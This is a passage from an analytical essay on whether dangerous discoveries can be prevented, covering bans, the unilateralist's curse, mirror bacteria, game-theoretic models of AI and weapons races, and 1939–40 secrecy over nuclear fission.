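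These cases show that people can slow a technology, sometimes by decades, but few show anyone preventing a discovery. Regulators who stop a vaccine trial are restraining development rather than discovery, because everyone already knows vaccines are possible. Penicillin was late because nobody made the effort, but a government that has heard of a decisive weapon is likely to try. The case of gene-edited babies supports both sides. A scientist in China edited embryos that became children, but he went to prison for it and the practice has not spread.

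Sandberg's survey of bans helps explain the mixed record. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the work is cheap and easy to hide, the rewards are high, or many parties have a say. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, but it is now an ordinary food. By contrast, states agreed in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears to be low.

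None of the bans he examined was completely effective, and he expects somebody to develop cheap, deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law says. But he finds research easier to stop than an existing technology, because scientists usually work openly, in institutions that want funding and a good reputation, whereas criminals who make drugs are already breaking the law. That gives some hope of preventing a discovery, but the people with a reason to object seldom hear about a technology early enough to stop it.

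### If I don't, someone else will

The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" is almost right when ten groups are working towards a discovery, but badly wrong when only two are. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of making the discovery in any given year. With ten groups, it will take about 2.5 years on average. If one drops out, the average rises to about 2.7 years, a delay of about ten weeks. With two groups, the average is a little over ten years, and it rises to twenty if one drops out.

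Each of the ten groups can truthfully say that its own work brings the discovery only ten weeks nearer. Yet if all ten carry on for this reason, they make the discovery within a few years, whereas nobody makes it if they all stop. The excuse holds only if the other groups' behaviour is fixed, so it does not apply when one group's decision changes what the others do, such as by persuading them to stop or setting an example that they follow.

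Even when the excuse is true, it shows only that the harm is small. It does not give anyone a reason to do the work, which was Bostrom's point when he replied that such a scientist is wasting her time.

### Do small advances compound?

In 2023, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for arguing that a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers mattered little to the pace of AI, since others would have developed it anyway. Conjecture replied that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small push now can have large effects later and bring a catastrophe "significantly earlier". A graph showed a slightly raised curve reaching the danger line well before the original.

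A commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected that the push shown in the graph was not small, since it was worth between a third and a half of all the time remaining. He added that if capability grows exponentially, there is nothing to gain by thinking about compounding, because the deadline moves by however long one estimates the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance.

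Suppose the level of capability, C, grows according to dC/dt = kC. From a starting level C₀, it reaches a dangerous level D after ln(D/C₀)/k years. A discovery that suddenly multiplies C by 1 + a brings that date forward by ln(1 + a)/k years, which is the time the field would have taken to grow by the same proportion without the discovery. The size of this shift does not depend on when the discovery is made or how far the field is from the dangerous level.

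Suppose capability doubles every year, starts at 1, and becomes dangerous at 1,024. Without the discovery, that takes ten years. A discovery today that raises capability by 10% takes it to 1.1, a level it would otherwise have reached in about fifty days, so the danger arrives about fifty days sooner. Nine years later, capability is 563 with the discovery and 512 without it. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 51, which is the effect Conjecture noticed, but the field still crosses it in about fifty days because capability is growing much faster by then. Shah's reply also holds for growth faster than exponential, provided that the pace depends only on the field's current capability.

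Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding. In its example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and is worth about $12 billion ten years later. Shah asked why a discovery should be worth the same amount whether it came early or late. If total investment is $20 billion and also grows by 20% a year, an extra $2 billion is about six months' growth. Ten years later, when the total is about $124 billion, $2 billion is about a month's growth. So a contribution of fixed size does move the deadline more if it comes early, but this is because the field is small then and would have taken longer to make the contribution itself.

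An early advance may bring later discoveries forward by less time than it first saved. Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because progress also depends on investment, chip production and newly trained researchers, which all take time. An early advance also reduces overhang, the stock of unused potential that permits a sudden jump, and this should slow later progress too. Christiano thought the time gained later might be worth more than the time lost now, because people invest more in safety as the danger gets closer, and safety research becomes more useful.

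Conjecture's argument that others might not have made the discovery for a long time was better than the argument from compounding. It thought large language models became dominant by historical accident, and that the field might have gone a very different way without two early successes. It also claimed that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, stayed within a small circle of users for a few years before laboratories adopted it. Another commenter replied that the technique spread as soon as models were good enough to benefit, so the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. A growth equation can't settle these disagreements about history. Shah's rule is sound, but applying it requires knowing how long others would have taken, which nobody can observe.

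### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if enough people are able to make a harmful discovery, somebody will probably make it, even if everyone cares only about the common good and would give up any discovery they thought was harmful. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an initiative, such as publishing a dangerous result, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the initiative is harmful, but each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^N, or 29%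 for two people, 50% for four, 58% for five and 82% for ten. The risk grows even though nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, because the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of people.

Joseph Rotblat may be a real example. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion, and correctly assumed that physicists elsewhere could realise it too. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the German danger outweighed his reasons for silence and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his coauthors leave open whether his decision was a mistake.

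The paper's first remedy is to share evidence and reasoning in the hope that people will agree. But people often still disagree after hearing everything, and when the question is whether to publish a dangerous result, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm.

The next remedy needs no communication. Before acting, each person asks what she should believe if her estimate were the most favourable in the group, since that is the case in which her decision matters. She should then proceed only if her estimate is more than barely positive. If initiatives are neutral on average and their values vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four people would undertake the harmful initiative about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still undertake one worth +1 about 94% of the time.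 Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do these calculations, but a rough version is easy. A scientist who finds that she alone wants to proceed should take that as evidence that she is wrong.

The last remedy is to let the group or an institution decide, while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought" in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the losses substantially, because the decision would rest on an arbitrary person's estimate instead of the highest one. Laws, votes and journal screening are more sensible versions of the same idea.

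However, real scientists' errors are not independent, because scientists read the same papers and attend the same conferences. If ten scientists all made exactly the same error, the group would be no more likely to go wrong than one scientist alone. It is also unclear whether deference is a good rule in general. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes a concession in the original paper on the unilateralist's curse that history does not clearly support conformity. People who defied a consensus have often been right. The case for deference is strongest when an action is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, because a group that has wrongly waited can still go ahead later.

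The curse also works in reverse. When an agreement needs every party's consent, as a treaty may, the party most pessimistic about it can block it. Prevention can therefore suffer from both problems, since it can take only one party to block a ban or to make the discovery because it is optimistic about the results.

### Mirror life

A group of biologists is now trying to prevent a discovery in their own field. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. No such bacterium exists, but chemists already make mirror-image molecules, some of which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

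The properties that make the molecules useful could make the organism dangerous. Immune systems and many of the enzymes that break down molecules recognise them by their shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might also fail to kill it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

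In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out these dangers in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risk, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group advised against creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away and would require large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it is ten to thirty years away. But the geneticist George Church is quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published work.

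Some scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The warning concedes that a mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but says it might thrive anyway because so little would attack it. Early in 2025, the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported another criticism, by a Dr. Perrin, that the warning had said too little about how the immune system could respond and the many drugs that might help. The warning had considered at least one countermeasure, mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria, and concluded that it would probably not be enough.

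Experiments on mirror molecules can narrow this disagreement, but nobody can observe how a complete mirror organism would behave without making one, which favours caution. If Ellington is right, little would be lost by not making the organism, because nobody has identified a use for it that would justify even a small chance that he is wrong.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, has a different objection. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article by Stephen Ornes, he says that mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present-day science. He and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. Their position is compatible with a ban on creating the organisms themselves. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that work on mirror molecules continue, on the grounds that it does not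 directly enable anyone to create the bacteria.

The attempt has had some early success. Governments in the European Union, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that by February 2026 the people who issued the warning believed nobody was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. Several American funders had said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or that they wanted the synthetic biology they supported to avoid enabling it. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and on how to govern the steps leading to a mirror bacterium, and published its proceedings in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning that year, according to the news site KZ24.

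RAND, an American research institute, went further in July 2026 with a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that containment and defence may already be impossible once the first organism exists, so governments cannot wait for an accident before regulating. It also argues that the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work, and that an effort limited to American allies might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. RAND therefore wants the United States to begin by engaging China in open scientific work and shared risk assessments.

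Several things make prevention easier here than in most of the cases so far:

- Hardly anyone wants the organism. The authors can think of no beneficial use for mirror bacteria, and people can have the useful mirror molecules without them.

- Coming first brings no obvious advantage. A mirror bacterium that spread out of control would endanger its makers too, so a country that fears a rival's project gains little by starting its own. RAND does worry that some government might wrongly expect to control it as a weapon.

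- The work is still difficult and needs unusual supplies. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers of custom reagents and synthetic enzymes screen their customers, and that funders restrict money for high-risk projects. Neither measure would have helped much against a bomb made of glass and a battery.

- The warning came early, from people who knew how to do the work and might have done it. There was no industry to lobby against them, and few careers depended on the final step.

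Prevention is difficult mainly because other research keeps making the final step easier. Scientists are building longer mirror nucleic acids and larger mirror proteins, and others are trying to construct ordinary cells from scratch, which could provide a blueprint for a mirror cell. Think Global Health lists this work among the advances that could make mirror bacteria possible in the coming decades, even though it also supports continuing the medical research. If making a mirror bacterium cost $500 million today and the cost halved every three years, it would cost about $500,000 after thirty years, and a few large funders' refusal to pay would then do little to prevent it. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to arrive eventually in this way.

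Lasting prevention would therefore also have to cover some of the enabling work, and that is harder to agree on because much of it is useful. In its project on *Mirror life research trajectories*, RAND's European branch found no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor. If scientists and governments cannot agree on one, the present restraint may still delay the discovery by a decade or two. They could use that time to test Ellington's objection and look for the countermeasures that the scientists who wrote the warning could not find.

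## When it matters who makes the discovery first

Nobody gains much by being the first to make a mirror bacterium. Racing makes sense only when it matters who wins. The usual argument for it goes like this:

1. A rival is trying to make the discovery and can succeed.
2. The rival would do more harm with it than we would.
3. Whoever makes the discovery first will control the technology for a long time.
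4. Racing does not itself make a catastrophe much more likely.
5. So we should race.

Drexler argued in roughly this way that democracies should lead in nanotechnology, and some people now argue similarly that the United States must build superintelligence before China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, so that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

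### A small model

Let q be the chance that the more careful side makes the discovery first. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if it does, and b the chance if its rival does. The total risk is then

qa + (1 − q)b

Racing raises q, which lowers the total if a is smaller than b. But racing may also raise a and b, since everyone has less time for precautions. The numbers in the two cases below are illustrative. In both, racing raises q from 0.4 to 0.8.

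If a group's rival is reckless, racing can reduce the risk of disaster. In one example, the chance of disaster is 50% if the rival makes the discovery first, whether or not the group races. If the group is first, the chance is 5% without racing and 8% with it, because the group is hurrying. But racing also raises the group's chance of being first from 40% to 80%, so it roughly halves the total risk, from 32% to 16.4%. Racing would reduce the total risk as long as the chance of disaster when the group is first stayed below 27.5%.

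In the other case, the two sides are similar. Racing raises the risk if the careful side wins (a) from 20% to 30%, and the risk if the other side wins (b) from 30% to 40%. Racing also doubles the careful side's chance of winning, but everyone is worse off because the overall risk still rises from 26% to 32%.

The results differ because the benefit of racing is the increase in q multiplied by the gap between a and b. Against the reckless rival, the benefit is 0.4 × 45, or 18 percentage points, while hurrying adds only 2.4 points of danger. Between similar rivals, the benefit is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, while hurrying adds 10 points of danger. Racing therefore makes sense only if the rival is much worse or the race is nearly harmless.

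To add prevention to the model, suppose an attempt succeeds with chance s, and that if it fails, the two sides carry on as they would have without a race. Waiting also exposes the world to a background risk d from other dangers. The total risk is about d + (1 − s) times the risk without a race. With a reckless rival and d at 1%, prevention beats racing only if s is above about 52%. That may be realistic for something hardly anyone wants, but it is hard to achieve when a hostile state is already at work. Between similar rivals, even an attempt at prevention that is certain to fail carries a risk of 27%, compared with 32% for racing. Attempting prevention is also safer than doing neither if s is above about 4%.

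The model also assumes that people agree on what counts as a catastrophe. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. On these assumptions, it should go ahead. But suppose someone in a third country cares only about human survival, and thinks a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. For her, American restraint lowers the risk from 10% to 2%. She could therefore oppose racing even if she agreed with the American government about every probability.

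### If a premise is false

If there is no rival, the careful side will be first at any speed, and hurrying only raises *a*. In the reckless-rival case with the rival removed, the risk is 5% at a normal pace and 8% in a hurry. The United States has overestimated a rival before. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built up its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, when the United States had 40. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think Americans may be making a similar mistake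 about China, which in their view does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They worry that American haste could provoke China into racing.

A real rival may also respond by speeding up, and q rises from 0.4 to 0.8 only if it doesn't. If the reckless rival matches every step, q stays at 0.4 while a rises to 8%, and the total risk goes from 32% to 33.2%. The case for racing is therefore strongest when one side has something the other cannot quickly copy, such as better scientists or a supply of rare materials.

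If the rival would do no more harm than we would, the risk is the same whoever wins, and racing can only add to it. The premise that the rival would do more harm is the easiest to believe without good evidence, since each side can see itself as the less dangerous one. Even a side with better intentions may not be much safer if it can't control the technology, or if winning gives a few of its own people enough power to seize the state, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

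The premise about lasting control is also doubtful. Alexander points out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, and let the Soviet Union steal the designs. If the reckless rival has an even chance of obtaining the technology after the careful side gets it first, and would be just as dangerous then, racing lowers the risk only from 41.5% to 34.8%. If the rival is certain to obtain it later, racing raises the risk slightly, from 51% to about 53%. These figures leave out any benefit from the lead itself. Drexler wanted a lead to build defences, and even a temporary lead can be very valuable if they are ready before the rival catches up.

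Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if military capability jumped too quickly for other states to keep pace or intervene, and the winner had a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. They think this makes the race itself dangerous. A rival can keep up if its spies can steal the research, but a nuclear-armed rival that can't steal it and expects to lose may attack the data centres before the project finishes.

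They consider three ways the United States might avoid that danger, and think each fails. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but energy use and supply chains would reveal a project that size. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to be careful.

The risk that racing provokes a war is a serious objection to an argument that relies on a decisive advantage, but how serious depends on the other numbers. Against the reckless rival, racing would have to raise the risk of war by nearly 16 percentage points to cancel its benefit. Between similar rivals, racing is a mistake even if there is no risk of attack.

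### Racing to the precipice

The more competitors cut their precautions to go faster, the more racing raises a and b. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams trying to build the first AI would cut them. The model also fits other technologies for which coming first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI works with 70% probability and causes a disaster with 30% probability.

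A team that builds a working AI receives 1, and every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losing team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by skipping precautions.

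Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would want to change its choice given what the others are doing. The simplest version is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting someone else win, is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with chance 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

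safety = μ / (en)

and the teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each is less likely to win anyway and so loses less by gambling.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster they imply for some sample values:

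| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is seldom weak. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the general worry about extra teams. As *Prizes, Shared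 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

More surprisingly, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up, divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the numbers, as the table shows.

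The same rule gives some support for seeking a lead. If the leader is ahead by at least e, it takes full precautions, because no other team would gain by overtaking it. But the teams in the model cannot choose their capability. If real competitors all try to pull ahead, they may spend more on speed and end up just as close together as before.

All the teams in the model are equally careful by nature, so none is a Dr. Good whose victory would be worth some extra risk. The model can therefore show how competition raises a and b, but not whether racing is worthwhile. It also leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins, and it doesn't let teams wait until they understand the technology better.

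### Luck and waiting

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with higher performance is more likely to win but not certain to. The size of its advantage depends on a number m, called decisiveness. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, and about 65% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the stronger state always wins, and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

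More luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to help a state win. It also changes when shared knowledge is dangerous. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, letting the states know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6. Below that, it is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger when they discover they are close. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. So the warning against sharing information applies mainly when a small advantage nearly decides the race, which is more likely near the end of a project than at the start.

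In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of caution depends on what the other state does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's recklessness affects the risk of disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait and learn before they use a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles by using the technology early. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. A country that pulls ahead of a bitter enemy may become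 less safe, though it may do better if it gets so far ahead that the enemy has no realistic chance.

The same paper shows that safety research can backfire. Suppose two states have been using a weak version of a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster, because the powerful version has a 30% chance. Researchers lower the 30% to 15%, and both states decide this is acceptable and switch to the powerful version. The risk they run has tripled. This applies only when states have been avoiding the riskiest version, because if they were already using it, making it safer would reduce their risk.

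### Whether competitors can hold back

Katzke and Futerman doubt that states are bound to race. They think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In that case, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

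That is not much trust to require, but the answer depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing tend to think that winning alone would be very good, while Katzke and Futerman think it would be nearly as bad as losing. Calling the situation a trust dilemma therefore does not settle their disagreement.

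*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger won't stop the race by itself, because the catastrophe counts equally in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides whether to wait. That makes sense if a competitor thinks the catastrophe is just as likely whether it waits or not.

The danger does matter in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because a firm can reduce it by slowing down. Two firms choose how fast to develop their AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

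Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 5% if both held back to the pace of safety research. Both are then better off holding back if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5% a year, but they may still race. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and holding back is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both outcomes are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. The firms count only their own lost profits, however, so they could keep racing at risks far higher than the public would accept.

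Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, secrecy often helps. The results differ because teams in that paper choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use it to check that their rival is still holding back.

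There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices also raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

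The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses.

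The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so people might behave differently if a disaster would ruin both. But if governments also copy their rivals' recklessness, a careful side that cuts corners to get ahead will raise b as well as a. Assuming that b stays at 50% in the reckless-rival case would then make racing look better than it is.

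## The fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb as tests

Some of the physicists who raced to build the fission bomb had first tried to keep others from learning how to make one, and several later advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Much of the record on both sides is now open, so one can compare what these physicists believed about their rivals with what the rivals were doing.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

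After thinking of the chain reaction in 1933, Szilard patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also suspected him of wanting the patent for the money.

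In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough neutrons to cause more fissions. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

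In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was one of the few able to detect the neutrons. He said physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission research, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

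The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them back. Szilard and his friends spent the next few weeks seeking support from other physicists. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a group in Washington working on fission. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along with the plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

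The plan still needed the French, but Joliot refused in April. His group believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They expected others to publish anyway, so staying silent would cost the French the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the proposal. They also thought that private manuscripts would reach Germany, and that physicists there surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.

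A misunderstanding made things worse, because the French had read that the Washington group's neutron results were already in the American press and did not realize that those results concerned a harmless side effect of fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the plan. Either way, Joliot seems to have believed that the Americans were not keeping the secret themselves.

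Joliot's mistake was a version of "if I don't, someone else will". The French thought scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was willing to wait. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

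Nobody can say how long secrecy would have lasted if Joliot had agreed. German physicists knew about fission and could have looked for the neutrons on their own. But war was five months away, and even a short delay might have mattered.

### The withheld graphite measurement

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans mostly continued. In 1940 Szilard tried again to get them to stop, beginning by withholding a paper of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work.

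A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but kept the result secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium.

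In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process without realising its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already arranging for journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which would decide whether to hold them back. He promised that authors would eventually get credit for the date of their work. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

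This second attempt succeeded partly because Germany was defeating France, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. Weart thinks its success might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If they had seen Fermi's result, they might have built a reactor with graphite, a form of carbon.

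However, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany could not have made suitable graphite anyway. A material's capture cross section, given here in millibarns, measures how readily it absorbs neutrons. One German physicist had calculated that carbon could work as a moderator only if its capture cross section was below 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 for the best graphite made in quantity in Germany, and attributed 7.5 of this to the carbon itself.

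Bothe was wrong about carbon, whose true figure under these conditions is about 3.2, but he was right that German graphite was unsuitable. Park and colleagues recalculate its figure as 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in the first American reactor. The German graphite contained far more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. A working reactor made with graphite at 7.7 would have been impractically large.

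The Germans also discovered the boron without Fermi's help, when Wilhelm Hanle detected it in the same graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the boron but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and it needed its remaining coke for steel. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

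If Fermi's measurement had been published, Bothe would therefore have learned sooner that impurities were to blame, but he would still have lacked better coke. After the war a Siemens manager claimed that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, so an early warning might have helped somewhat, although the American reactor project ordered 250 tons of graphite. Secrecy probably held Germany back much less than Weart thought. It was still a sensible precaution, because it had little downside for the Americans and they had no way of knowing in 1940 that German graphite was so poor.

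### The race with Germany

Smyth notes that the group of émigrés around Szilard also led the early efforts to get government support for fission research. On 2 August 1939, four months after Joliot's refusal, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support the work. Since they could no longer count on preventing the discovery, they wanted the United States to make it before Germany did.

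The American government was slow to start racing. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, an official named Adamson suspected the émigrés at an early meeting of wanting public money for private research, and offered them $6,000 for graphite. Roosevelt did not approve a serious atomic programme until October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

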